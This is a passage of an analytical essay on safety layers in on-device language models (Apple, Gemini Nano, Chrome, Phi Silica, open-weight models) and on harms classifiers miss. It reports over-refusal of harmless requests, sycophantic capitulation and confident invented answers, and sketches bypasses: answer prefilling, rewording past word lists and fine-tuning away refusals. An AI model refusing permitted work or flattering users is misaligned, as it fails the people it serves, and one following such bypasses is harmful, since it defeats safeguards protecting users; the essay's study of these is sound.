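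Apple says it compared the 2025 model's safety with that of other companies' models, but its article gives no scores. *A First Look*, a test by the security company CyCraft, found that the on-device model performed strongly against both fixed and adversarial test prompts. Adding emphasis in capital letters to the prompt measurably improved the results. Harmful requests in technical language were a possible weak point. These overall results are encouraging, but they don't show how much is due to the generator's training and how much to the guard.

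### The third generation

In June 2026 Apple announced its third generation of models, which it built with Google. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced, for the most capable devices, has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time.

The larger model stays in flash storage, which is plentiful on a phone but slow. For each prompt, a small network selects the most suitable groups of weights, called experts. The device copies them into working memory alongside the shared weights, which are always active. The network updates its selection from time to time as the model generates the answer. At 2 bits per weight, the rate Apple used in 2025, the whole model would take up 5 GB of storage, but 4 billion active weights would need only 1 GB of working memory.

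This weakens the argument that a guard's memory would be better used for a larger generator, since a vendor can now enlarge the generator mostly with flash storage. It also makes trained refusals harder to test, because they have to hold for every selection of experts, and safety-tuning might work less well with some selections than with others. A separate guard doesn't have this problem because it reads only the text.

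Apple's short account of the new models' safety lists the taxonomy, multilingual alignment in post-training, "language-specific guardrail models" and red teaming refined by native speakers. The guardrail wording suggests Apple may have moved from one multilingual guard to several guards for different languages, though it could be shorthand. Separate guards should be more accurate in each language but might struggle with messages that mix languages, as Singlish does.

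In the announcement, Apple says that the models show "significant progress" in following its principles for responsible AI, but it gives no safety figures. The main comparison is of general quality, with human graders preferring AFM 3 Core's answers on 45.6% of prompts and the 2025 model's on 23.3%. The graders assessed instruction following, truthfulness and presentation.

In its 2026 article, Apple said it would give more detail in a technical report "later this summer". Apple added a note to its 2025 article when the previous report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, came out on 17 July 2025. The 2026 article has no such note, so the new report may not have appeared. The previous report lists content filtering and locale-specific evaluation among the safeguards.

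### What an app developer can switch off

Apps reach the generator through Apple's Foundation Models framework, which applies the guardrails by default. Apple's developer documentation page *SystemLanguageModel* defines them as controls that flag sensitive content in the model's input and output. According to Apple's 2025 talk, the input includes the user's text, the developer's instructions and tool calls, in which the model uses a function of the app such as a recipe search. A developer's own wording can therefore cause a block.

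The alternative is a permissive setting for content transformations, meant for apps that rework text the user already has. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, an Apple engineer described it as a way to "turn the guardrails off". The exception makes sense because a summary of an article about a murder contains little that wasn't in the article, whereas a request to write something original could produce new harmful text.

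The setting applies only to plain text and has no effect on guided generation, where the software restricts the model to tokens that fit the required format. If a field must hold a number from 1 to 5, the model can't write a refusal in it. This is probably why a refusal in guided generation reaches the app as an error, while a refusal in plain text can look like any other answer.

| What happened | What the app receives | Does the permissive setting help? |
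|---|---|---|
| The guard blocked plain text | A guardrail error | Yes |
| The guard blocked guided generation | A guardrail error | No |
| The generator refused in plain text | Often just a sentence declining the request | No |
| The generator refused in guided generation | A refusal error | No |

Azish (2026), in *Fixing guardrailViolation in Foundation Models*, calls the guardrail error the framework's most confusing error because it can also mean that the guard's files are missing. An app may therefore tell users their request was unsafe when the actual cause is an incomplete download.

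Developers who need guided generation have to work around the guard. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the developer of the snooker app that failed on Judd Trump's name asked whether the model should output only a player's number, with the app adding the name afterwards. That would keep the name out of the answer, but the app would also have to remove it from the request. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, an Apple engineer advised rephrasing the prompt without sensitive words or, if it was short, adding detail. These suggestions are reasonable for harmless requests, but someone with a harmful request could follow them too.

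With these settings, a developer can compare Apple's safety-trained generator with and without its guard. Apple doesn't offer an untuned generator, so nobody outside the company can test the guard as a replacement for safety-tuning. Outsiders can count how many harmful prompts cause guardrail errors, but they can't measure how well the guard would recognise the harmful answers an untuned generator would write.

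### What Apple leaves to the app

The framework's guardrails are a minimum that applies to every app, and Apple expects developers to add safeguards for their own subject. In a talk, Apple gives the example of an app that invents bagel recipes. A recipe with nuts could endanger people with allergies, but a filter for hate or violence isn't designed to block it. Apple suggests showing an allergy warning or letting users enter their dietary restrictions so that the app can filter the recipes.

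For a trivia game that should avoid controversial topics, Apple suggests extra instructions or a list of forbidden keywords. Developers with the right skills can also train a classifier, which Apple calls a more robust solution. After blocking a request, Apple's image generator, Image Playground, lets the user undo the prompt that caused the error.

A developer can train an adapter for a special task, but has to retrain it for each new version of the model. Apple's documentation lists three versions so far, for system versions 26.0 to 26.3, 26.4 and 27.0, so an app that supported all three would need three adapters. Training an adapter on an app's own examples could also weaken the generator's refusals. The guardrails are useful here because they don't depend on the generator's weights.

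### The filter files

In July 2025, a developer known as BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of Apple's filter files, another safety layer that Apple's articles hardly mention. Hacker News Highlights' *7.7.25* (2025) lists the announcement among the ten most popular posts of 7 July on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. The files contain lists of words and phrases, with separate folders for different models and features, so the email-reply feature can have different rules from the image generator.

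A rule can reject a text, remove a phrase from it or replace the phrase with another. Some rules match an exact phrase, while others use regular expressions, which are patterns that can match several spellings or ignore capital letters.

Unlike a guard model, rules that remove or replace words can edit a text and let the rest through. This keeps a useful answer that contains one bad word, but it can also distort the meaning. If a user asks for a summary of a harassment complaint, removing a slur may hide what the complaint is about.

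In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a thread on the forum Tildes about the filter entries, one reader thought that at least some of the lists were for image generation, and that Apple included slurs and insults to prevent headlines about its AI drawing them. The same reader asked why Apple had built a model that could depict those words. The question is fair, because Apple would hardly need the list if its data filtering had removed every trace of these ideas from the image model.

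Another reader found that the American list for suggested email replies banned "black americans", "white people" and "illegal immigrant". The first two phrases are neutral descriptions. Banning them may make sense for a feature that drafts short replies in the user's name, because a suggested reply that generalises about a racial group would embarrass both the user and Apple. In a tool that summarises news, the same rule would block much ordinary reporting. Separate lists for each feature let Apple be stricter in some features than in others.

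The Danish version of the list contained the same phrases, translated. The reader had expected terms that matter in Danish debates, such as "migrant", and concluded that Apple's aim was to avoid attention from the American media. The translation is better evidence of how Apple made the list than of its motive. Apple was still adding languages in mid-2025, and the Danish list may have been a first draft. But at least for this feature, the list falls short of Apple's statement that it consulted cultural experts and developed datasets for culture-specific risks.

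An older Apple filter varied more by region. Such variation makes it as easy to adapt rules to local censorship as to local culture. Citizen Lab's *Apple Engraving Censorship Explained* (2021) examined the words that Apple refused to engrave on its products. In mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, many of the blocked terms were political, including the Chinese for "freedom of the press". The lists for Japan, Canada and the United States were aimed at vulgar and racist language, but they were inconsistent. For example, Apple blocked one anti-Asian slur in Canada but not in Japan.

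Apple also considers its reputation when training the generator. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* describes 125 pages of guidelines for contractors who review the AI's responses. Apple asks the reviewers to pay close attention to topics marked as controversial and to flag content that might disparage its executives.

### Why word lists are blunt

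A word list matches spelling without regard to meaning. Suppose a company wants to stop its image generator from drawing Donald Trump. The table shows how three invented rules would treat five requests.

| Request | Block "trump" anywhere | Block the whole word "trump" | Block "donald trump" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw Donald Trump | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Draw Judd Trump playing snooker | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
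| Draw a trump card | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| Draw a man playing the trumpet | Blocked | Passes | Passes |
| Draw the US president elected in 2024 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The narrowest rule causes no false alarms here, but it would miss "Draw President Trump". None of the rules stops the last request, because it contains none of the words. A guard model could in principle handle all five correctly, because it has learned something about what the words refer to.

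A rule similar to the second one seems to have caused the snooker app's error, and a rule that searches for letters anywhere in a text could explain why Apple's system rejected a file name containing "SEX1S". But a guardrail error doesn't show whether a word list or a classifier caused it, and classifiers can also block harmless text because of a single word.

Word lists are still useful for a few narrow jobs. They use very little memory, add almost no delay and always give the same result for the same text. If a feature produces an offensive phrase that gets into the news, an engineer can block that exact phrase within minutes. Retraining the guard to recognise it would take longer and might change how it classifies other text.

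### Changing the rules on phones already in use

Apple can edit a word list quickly, but it still has to deliver the new version to phones. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) identified three ways Apple delivers smaller models, such as spam filters, to its devices. Some are part of the operating system and change only when it does. Apple sends out others separately so that it can test different versions on different devices. Devices download the rest on demand. Apple can change a word list or guard without a system update if it delivers it in either of the last two ways.

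There is some evidence that Apple's guardrails change independently of the generator. Apple's documentation lists no new version of the model between 26.4 and 27.0, yet in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that requests which had worked before began to cause guardrail errors around the release of 26.5. If the report is right, Apple changed the guard or its lists without changing the generator. This flexibility makes system-level safeguards attractive, but here Apple made the change and the app's developer had to deal with the new errors.

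### Filters that users can read

A phone that applies a list offline has to be able to read it, so encryption can slow down a determined owner but can't keep the list secret forever. It didn't keep the filter files secret, and the prompt files in macOS 15.1 needed no decryption. Many of Apple's other models are no better hidden. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from Apple's systems and found that 368, about a third, stored what the model had learned without any encryption they could recognise.

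A word list reveals far more to a reader than a model's weights do. The weights are millions of numbers, and it takes extensive testing to work out what they will block. Anyone who reads the list can see exactly which words it covers and which it omits, so someone who wants to insult a group can check whether Apple left that group's name out.

The same openness helps critics. The Tildes reader could see from the two lists alone that the Danish one was a translation. If Apple had trained the same American assumptions into a guard model, someone would have had to think of testing for them and write hundreds of Danish sentences to find them. A vendor could deliberately publish its lists and ask speakers of each language to correct them, although this would make the lists slightly easier to get around.

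The drawback is minor for Apple because the lists are only one of several layers. A request worded to avoid them still has to pass the guard model, and the generator may then refuse it. In the pure design, only the guard model could stop such a request.

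## Gemini Nano, Phi Silica and open-weight models: who controls the guard

A guard can stop only the text that passes through it, so whoever controls the software between the app and the generator decides whether a guard runs and how strict it is. Google and Microsoft, like Apple, put that software in the operating system. An app built around an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, has a guard only if the developer adds one.

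### Gemini Nano on Android

Android apps use Gemini Nano by sending each request to AICore, which runs the model and returns the result. Google's developer documentation page *Gemini Nano* shows safety checks before and after the model runs. AICore has no direct internet access, and only a few approved system packages can connect to it directly. Google can change the list of approved packages only through a full Android update, so an app can't easily reach the model without going through the checks.

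Zhang and Couque describe three layers of protection. Google trains every Gemini model, including Nano, with safety in mind. When it trains an adapter for a particular app, it adds safety examples suited to that app. Finally, filters check the prompt and the result before the app receives anything.

The adapter layer probably doesn't cover every request. Google's *Send custom requests with Gemini Nano direct model access* explains that ready-made features such as summarising and proofreading use adapters and built-in prompts, while developers who write their own prompts work with the base model. Safety for these custom requests presumably depends on the base training and the filters alone. They are also harder to make safe, because an open-ended prompt can lead to more kinds of harmful output than a feature that can only return one to three bullet points.

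Zhang and Couque write that the filters keep out unsafe content "without any loss in quality", but neither they nor Google's current documentation gives any figures. The claim holds for answers that pass, since a filter leaves them unchanged. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* makes a similar point about the larger Gemini models on its servers, where filters act as a barrier and don't directly influence the model's behaviour. But a user whose harmless request is blocked gets no answer, which is surely a loss of quality. Without a false positive rate from Google, nobody outside the company can tell how large that loss is.

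Developers also learn little from a block. Google's error codes for failed requests and responses include no harm category or score. Another set, *GenerativeAIException.ErrorCode*, lists safety filtering as only one possible cause of a processing error, so a developer who sees that error can't be sure the filter caused it.

Google handles some risks by contract. Its *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developers from bypassing the safety features, building apps that people under 18 are likely to use, or providing medical advice. A clinic that wanted to answer questions about doses would therefore need another model, even if the filters handled the subject well.

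Capawesome, which documents a plugin for sending custom prompts to Gemini Nano, warns developers that the output is "not moderated". This conflicts with Google's description of AICore, and Google is more likely to be right about its own service. The plugin's documentation also lists phones with an unlocked bootloader as unsupported. Owners must generally unlock the bootloader to replace the operating system, so if AICore enforces that rule, running the model without the filters on a modified version of Android is harder.

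### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Desktop Chrome has its own copy of Gemini Nano. *Intent to Ship* (Bogadi, 2026) proposed opening it to all websites through the Prompt API, which browser extensions had been able to use since June 2025. The API became available to websites with Chrome 148 in spring 2026. A website can now send its own prompts to a model on the visitor's computer, but "the browser picks the model," as Chrome engineer Reilly Grant wrote in the discussion that followed the proposal.

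The browser's maker also controls the guard. Chromium (2023), a file from the open-source project on which Chrome is based, defines the settings for a separate text-safety model. This model scores text in categories such as toxicity, sexual content and health, and Chrome filters out text that reaches the threshold for any category. Chrome can check the request, the response together with the request, and the unfinished response at set token intervals. If a feature has no settings for unfinished text, Chrome shows nothing until the whole response has passed.

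Chrome has an option that could reduce false alarms during streaming. It withholds new text while the answer looks unsafe, resumes if later words make the answer look safe again, and cancels it only if the complete text still fails the safety check. Chrome can also restrict a feature to languages that Google has approved for safety checks, which is sensible because small guards are often less accurate outside English.

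The settings differ from feature to feature. Chromium's *Allow text safety requirement to be configurable per feature* makes even the requirement to have the safety model a per-feature setting, so Google could require it for summaries but not for something else. The code alone doesn't show which checks apply to the Prompt API. Google's *The Prompt API* (2025, updated May 2026) describes neither a safety filter nor a way to adjust one. For narrower tasks such as rewriting, the draft web standard *Writing Assistance APIs* defines an error for output that the browser filtered as "harmful, offensive, or nonsensical". Chrome may well filter the Prompt API too, but developers would have to find out by testing.

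An output filter would be especially useful there because a website can write the beginning of the model's answer. Google offers this so that developers can set a format, for example by opening a block of code. But models often refuse in their first few words, so a website that started the answer with agreement might get past a trained refusal. An output filter would still check the rest of the answer.

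None of this gives Google control over the computer's owner. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* says that Chrome can't prevent people from seeing the model's weights on their own devices. *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (2026), an article by Island, a company that makes a browser for businesses, says the weights are in a single file in the user's Chrome folder. The code that runs them is closed-source, so using them elsewhere would take some work, and anyone who wants an unfiltered model can more easily download an open-weight one.

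Microsoft planned to offer the same interface in its Edge browser with a different model. But in May 2026, an Edge developer wrote in the discussion Bogadi had started that Microsoft would keep the interface switched off for now, mainly because of doubts about whether websites would work reliably with different models. If Microsoft does enable it, a website's prompt could pass in one browser and fail in the other.

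### Phi Silica on Windows

Microsoft defines Phi Silica's four harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) broadly. Sexual content includes text about anatomy, and violence includes text that describes weapons, so a museum's description of a sword could count as violence. The severity rating has to distinguish such text from a threat.

Because each category has separate limits for prompts and responses, a tool that helps moderators summarise abusive messages could accept fairly severe hate in the prompt but allow very little in the summary. Microsoft's page describes three settings:

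| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Low | Returns content rated 0 to 1 |
| Medium (the default) | Returns content rated 0 to 3 |
| High | Not available; Windows currently blocks content rated 3 or above |

The last two rows contradict each other on a response rated exactly 3, which Windows would both return and block. The sample code on the same page sets the limit for sexual content in prompts to "High", the setting that isn't available, and uses a "Minimum" setting that the text doesn't explain. These are probably mistakes in the documentation, but a developer whose app handles borderline text has to test what Windows does.

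If "High" is unavailable, the default is already the most permissive setting, and developers can only make the filter stricter. An adjustable guard would then be much less useful for a crime novelist's writing app. But Microsoft's platform card describes relaxing the filters for less sensitive uses while Windows continues to block the most severe content. Microsoft has published no evaluation figures for Phi Silica, so developers have no error rates to help them choose a setting.

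The filters don't eliminate the risk from jailbreaks and planted instructions, so Microsoft advises developers to supplement automated moderation with user reporting and human review of flagged content.

Like Apple's guardrails, the filters are still a useful backstop for apps whose own adapters might weaken the generator's refusals.

### When the developer supplies the guard

Google offers closely related models with and without a built-in guard. Google (2025) explains that the third version of Gemini Nano has the same architecture as Gemma 3n, an open-weight model, and suggests that developers without a recent Pixel phone test their prompts on Gemma. 9to5Google (2026) reported in April that code written for Gemma 4 would also work on phones with Gemini Nano 4. AICore filters prompts and answers on the phone, but no guard runs on the developer's laptop unless the developer adds one, such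 as ShieldGemma or Llama Guard. An app may therefore work well during development and then have prompts or answers blocked on a phone. If the developer instead ships Gemma inside the app, the developer decides which guard its users get, if any.

A guard is easy to leave out. In a typical app, it is one function call before the generator runs and another afterwards, and anyone who can edit the code can delete both. A developer may do this without bad intentions, because even a compressed guard can take up nearly half a gigabyte and make users wait, and its false alarms bring complaints.

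Weakening safety-tuning takes more work, because someone has to collect examples, train the model and check that it still writes well. But this is hardly a serious obstacle. Kim and Kim needed only 256 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary instructions, to teach small models to refuse most such requests, and it may not take many more examples to undo that training. Once one person has done it, they can publish the weights for others to download. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety-tuning by accident.

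The consequences depend on what remains. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which the guard misses 10% of harmful answers, to systems without a guard. It shows the share of harmful requests that succeed:

| | Guard running | No guard |
|---|---|---|
| Generator with safety-tuning | 2% | 20% |
| Generator without safety-tuning | 9% | 90% |

Removing either protection from the layered design leaves the other in place, but deleting two function calls from the pure design raises the share from 9% to 90%. This is a strong argument against releasing a lightly tuned open-weight model and counting on every developer to add a guard. Safety-tuning comes with the download, so even a careless developer has it by default.

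Neither protection will stop a determined person who has the weights and a suitable computer, but both can help people who never try to remove them, such as someone in distress who would otherwise receive a dangerous answer they didn't ask for. How much guards help depends on how many apps run them, which is hard to measure from outside. Download counts for guard models include researchers and companies that run them on servers, so a good estimate would require inspecting the apps.

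### What the provider can't see

On a phone, no provider can suspend someone who keeps rewording a harmful request. Suppose each new wording has a 2% chance of getting past the safeguards and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which is about 10% after five attempts and 87% after a hundred. A server that suspended accounts after five blocked requests would hold most people near the lower figure, although some would open new accounts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a guard that recognises one wording will often recognise the next, but persistence still helps the attacker.

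Google's usage quotas for Android apps may slow down automated guessing, but they don't distinguish a hundred jailbreak attempts from a hundred summaries.

The provider can still monitor use to a limited extent. Google's *Terms & Privacy* says that the Android interfaces don't send inputs or outputs to the company's servers, but they do send performance and usage measurements, which Google uses partly to detect misuse or abuse. These measurements might reveal an app making a suspicious number of requests, but they couldn't show what anyone asked.

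Microsoft leaves most of the monitoring to app developers. It recommends that they track how often moderation blocks something, prepare an incident plan and build in a switch that disables Phi Silica quickly. It also advises them not to log prompts or responses without the user's informed consent. Without those logs, developers may see that blocks have increased but not know why.

Even a count of blocks could reveal a faulty update, such as the Apple beta that rejected questions about Sweden. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) proposes a record for managed groups of devices that could be adapted for this purpose. It would list the software version, the kind of event and the type of task, but leave out messages and screenshots, and analysts would see no results for very small groups of devices. Chung and Badhe designed it to detect privacy problems after updates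 and haven't collected any data with it. With a field for guard errors, it could also show that one version blocks far more than the last. It would be much less useful for finding harmful answers that the guard missed, because those produce no error.

When a provider finds a weakness in an on-device model, it has to send a correction to every device, whereas a provider with a server could fix it for all its users at once. AICore manages updates to Gemini Nano, and Chrome updates the smaller models it uses in the background, but a device that stays offline keeps the old version. Nobody can update the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

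In return, users gain privacy that is hard to provide on a server. Zhang and Couque give the example of a keyboard that suggests replies. Code in a protected part of Android reads the conversation and passes it to Gemini Nano there, so the keyboard app gets the suggestions without direct access to the conversation. AICore then keeps no record of the conversation or the suggestions.

But running the model locally doesn't guarantee this privacy. Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, examined public documentation for four systems, including AICore. They gave AICore's design for not keeping data a 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, because Google specifies it clearly but they had no test results to confirm it. They couldn't determine who is accountable for the service or how Google reviews changes to it. Google's promises about AICore also don't cover what an app does with the text before or after the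 model processes it. Some requests may also leave the phone, because Google offers developers a tool that automatically sends them to a larger Gemini model on its servers when Gemini Nano isn't available.

When a model summarizes private messages or a diary, privacy is probably worth more than monitoring. Most of those requests are harmless, and the text is what people would least want a company to read. Monitoring would also do little to stop someone looking for dangerous instructions, who could switch to an open-weight model that no company watches. The case for monitoring would be stronger if a built-in model could give much more dangerous help than the open-weight ones.

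## What a harm classifier cannot enforce

Even a guard that ran in every app and never misclassified anything would let many bad answers through. A guard model assigns a label from a fixed list, and the app either shows the generator's answer or blocks it. If an answer is harmless but wrong, tactless or useless, the correct label is "safe", so the app shows the answer unchanged.

Suppose someone writes in a diary app that they have hardly cooked since their mother died. One reply acknowledges the loss and asks whether a friend could come round for dinner. Another offers five tips for a tidy kitchen. Neither reply fits a harm category, so even a perfect guard model would pass both. If the guard did block the second, the user would see an error message instead of a better reply.

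### Facts, care and patterns

Some answers are harmful because of facts that their wording doesn't reveal. "The polls close at 8 pm" is true in some places but could make voters miss the election where polls close earlier. A defamatory claim can read like a true one. Fedorov and colleagues acknowledge that defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date knowledge that their compressed guard lacks, and they recommend a more complex system for apps where these matter a lot. All three are still on the guard's list of categories, so a developer who reads only the list could expect more protection than the guard gives.

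Other situations require a careful reply. A patient might ask whether ibuprofen is safe with their blood-pressure tablets. The model should explain that some combinations are risky, ask which tablets they take and suggest checking with a pharmacist. A guard that forbids medical advice blocks this exchange, while one that permits it lets through a careless "yes" as readily as a good answer.

Flattery, stereotyping and dependence often show only across many answers. Praising one poem does no harm, but an assistant that praises every poem is useless as a critic. Cheng and colleagues link flattering AI to greater dependence on it (*Science*, 2026, cited in De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2026). A guard checks one exchange at a time, so it can classify a thousand exchanges correctly and still miss such a pattern.

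Microsoft's documentation for Phi Silica makes a similar distinction. The content filters cover only four harm categories. Microsoft lists invented facts and stereotypes separately, as limitations of the model, and leaves developers to test for them.

### Apple's news summaries

The best-known failure of this kind on phones involved Apple's notification summaries, which condense several alerts into one. On 21 November 2024, the feature reportedly combined three *New York Times* alerts into a notification that began "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest.

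In December, within days of the feature's launch in Britain, a summary of BBC alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, accused of murdering the healthcare executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The rest of the notification, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The Star's *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification* (2024) reported that the BBC announced its complaint on 13 December.

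Neither false headline contained hate, a threat or encouragement to self-harm. A crude filter might flag "shoots himself", but it would also flag the phrase in a true report. Software could have found these errors only by comparing each summary with the alert it came from.

Apple first promised an update that would make clearer when its software had written the text, according to a January statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). Critics replied that this did not go far enough, and the feature later misreported a *Washington Post* story. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to withhold the feature until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

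On 16 January 2025, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in test versions of its systems. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn. Summaries for other apps stayed on and appeared in italics. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) shows a new warning in the settings about possible errors.

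The news summaries returned with iOS 26 in 2025. People who switch them on see a red warning, and each summarised news notification has a footer saying that Apple Intelligence wrote it. During testing, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* still reported strange examples. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* gives one person's account of noticing about one wrong summary a week in iOS 18 and recalling none since the return. It also reports finding no new controversies, although many more people now had phones that could run the feature. Apple has said little about what it changed and has published no error rate. The model has since changed again. *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that many features in the September 2026 release use the next generation of Apple Intelligence.

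Apple's quick fixes were to add a label, a warning and an off switch, none of which changed the generator's weights. They limited the damage but did not make the summaries more accurate. If summaries did improve in iOS 26, the most likely reason is a better model.

### Stereotypes in summaries

In February 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics published *On-Device Foundational Biases*, an audit of bias in Apple's summaries. The researchers wrote 200 fictional news stories, each in four versions with a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian protagonist, and had Apple's model summarise every version ten times. According to The Decoder, the summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity in 53% of cases when the protagonist was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

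Each of these summaries could be accurate and inoffensive. The bias appears only when someone compares thousands of them, which no guard on a single phone does.

The researchers also wrote more than 70,000 scenarios about two people with different jobs, each with a pronoun that could refer to either person. In 77% of cases, the summary assigned the pronoun to one of them. About 67% of these assignments matched gender stereotypes, such as a female nurse and a male surgeon, whereas random guessing would match them about half the time.

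In 900 scenarios about other social traits, Apple's model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. One text didn't say which of two clients had tested positive, but the summary said it was the gay client. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 invented associations in only 6% of cases, and 59% of those were stereotyped. Invented stereotyped associations therefore appeared in about 11% of Apple's summaries and 3.5% of Gemma's. Apple's model is three times as large, so small size alone can't explain its result.

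These rates are weak evidence of how the feature handles ordinary messages. As AppleInsider points out, the researchers made their texts ambiguous on purpose and ran them through developer tools. Those tools give access to Apple's general model without the adapter that Apple trains for its own summaries, so the real feature could be better or worse.

### Invented facts in small generators

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, compared the same general model from Apple with three others of similar size. They used 110 questions with false premises, such as when Denmark won the cricket World Cup, along with ordinary factual questions and 310 harmless texts to summarise. A good response to a false-premise question declines to answer or corrects the premise. The researchers counted a wrong answer as confident if the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more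 out of 100.

| | Apple | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Ministral, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises: confident invented answers | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Factual questions: confident wrong answers | 67.9% | 66.0% | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| Harmless texts: refused | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Summaries supported by the source | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

Apple's model was the best at keeping to a source and the worst at indicating that a question had no answer. This fits Apple's advice not to rely on the model for facts. Apple trained the model for safety, so safety-tuning alone doesn't prevent invented facts.

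The comparison is weakened because Pandey and colleagues ran Apple's model with guided generation and ran the others on a server without it. A required answer field may have made Apple's model more likely to answer. Guided generation could also explain why Apple's permissive setting barely changed the refusals, since that setting works only for plain text. The researchers also did not record the system version, so the figures may not apply to iOS 27.

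Users would struggle to spot the errors. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. A classifier trained on 15 visible features of the answers, such as length and hedging, had an AUC of 0.55. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Larger models usually do better. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger model from each of five families, apparently by how often they answer when they should abstain. The smaller model did so more often in every family except Ministral. In the Qwen family, the rate was 38% at 4 billion parameters and 13% at 9 billion.

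It is less clear whether light tuning makes this worse. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reviews evidence that training a model on facts it didn't know can increase its errors about facts it did know. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model answered 16.7% of questions correctly before factual fine-tuning and 8.5% after. A lightly tuned generator avoids some of this risk if its training teaches format and manner without adding facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) proposes self-distillation, where a copy of the model saved early in training guides the rest of the training.

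But a model also needs training to learn when to say "I don't know". In the Gemma experiment, a model trained to abstain did so on 63.7% of the questions where it should have, and only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate. Simple fine-tuning therefore does not easily solve the problem, and according to the review, the effect of training on human feedback is debated.

### Flattery in small generators

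Researchers call flattery and excessive agreement sycophancy. The easiest kind to measure is a model's willingness to abandon a correct answer because a user prefers a wrong one. De Marez and colleagues describe how this happens with a margin:

margin = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

A user's claim reduces the margin by an amount called the push. If the push is larger than the margin, the model switches to the user's answer. For example, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and the wrong one 20% has a margin of about 1.39. A push of 1.5 lowers the correct answer's probability to 47%, so the model switches to the wrong one.

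The researchers tested 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions they could answer. The models accepted a wrong answer 17% of the time when the user was very unsure of it, 47% when the user was very sure and 55% when the prompt cited an expert. Mentioning the user's profession without suggesting an answer had almost no effect.

Size mattered most, and it also changed the effect of instruction tuning. The researchers compared 23 raw models with versions trained to follow instructions, and the tuned version resisted better in 17 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, the size that phones use. Among models below 7 billion parameters, tuning that hurt raised the worst-case rate of giving in by a median of 42 points, while tuning that helped lowered it by 9.

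Those tuned versions had been through their makers' full training, so the comparison doesn't show which stage caused the damage. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested models with 7 and 8 billion parameters at each available training stage. After a model answered correctly, they replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The raw models mostly kept their answers, and every trained version gave in more often than its raw counterpart.

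Sycophancy had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the stage closest to light tuning. In Tülu 3, it was worst at this stage and preference training then reduced it, but in OLMo 2, each later stage increased it. A developer therefore can't avoid sycophancy by stopping training early, and may miss a stage that would have reduced it.

A user who named a wrong answer had even more influence. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, the trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer. The rate rose to 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to the model's correct answer. In several models, how strongly the model had favoured the correct answer hardly affected whether it switched.

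All of these questions were multiple-choice, so the results don't measure whether models praise bad poems. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) comes closer by having small models score fantasy characters from images. Larger models were much less sycophantic (the correlation between size and sycophancy was −0.96), but the reported statistics imply that the paper tested only six models.

A sycophantic reply such as "You're right, I'm sorry, the answer is B" contains nothing for a harm classifier to flag. Researchers often try to reduce sycophancy by changing the model's weights instead. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), for example, applies reinforcement learning to five generators with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

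### Adding other checkers

Defenders of the pure design can reply that a guard can check for more than harm. A developer can add a checker for each further requirement, and this works well for some of them. For example, ordinary code can check whether an email reply is under 50 words, and guards such as DynaGuard can check whether an answer stays on topic or follows a written rule.

Factual support is the most developed case. A groundedness checker takes a source text and a claim and checks whether the source supports the claim. It doesn't have to establish whether the claim is true, so it needs far less knowledge than a guard for defamation. Given the original alert about an arrest warrant, a good checker would reject "Netanyahu arrested".

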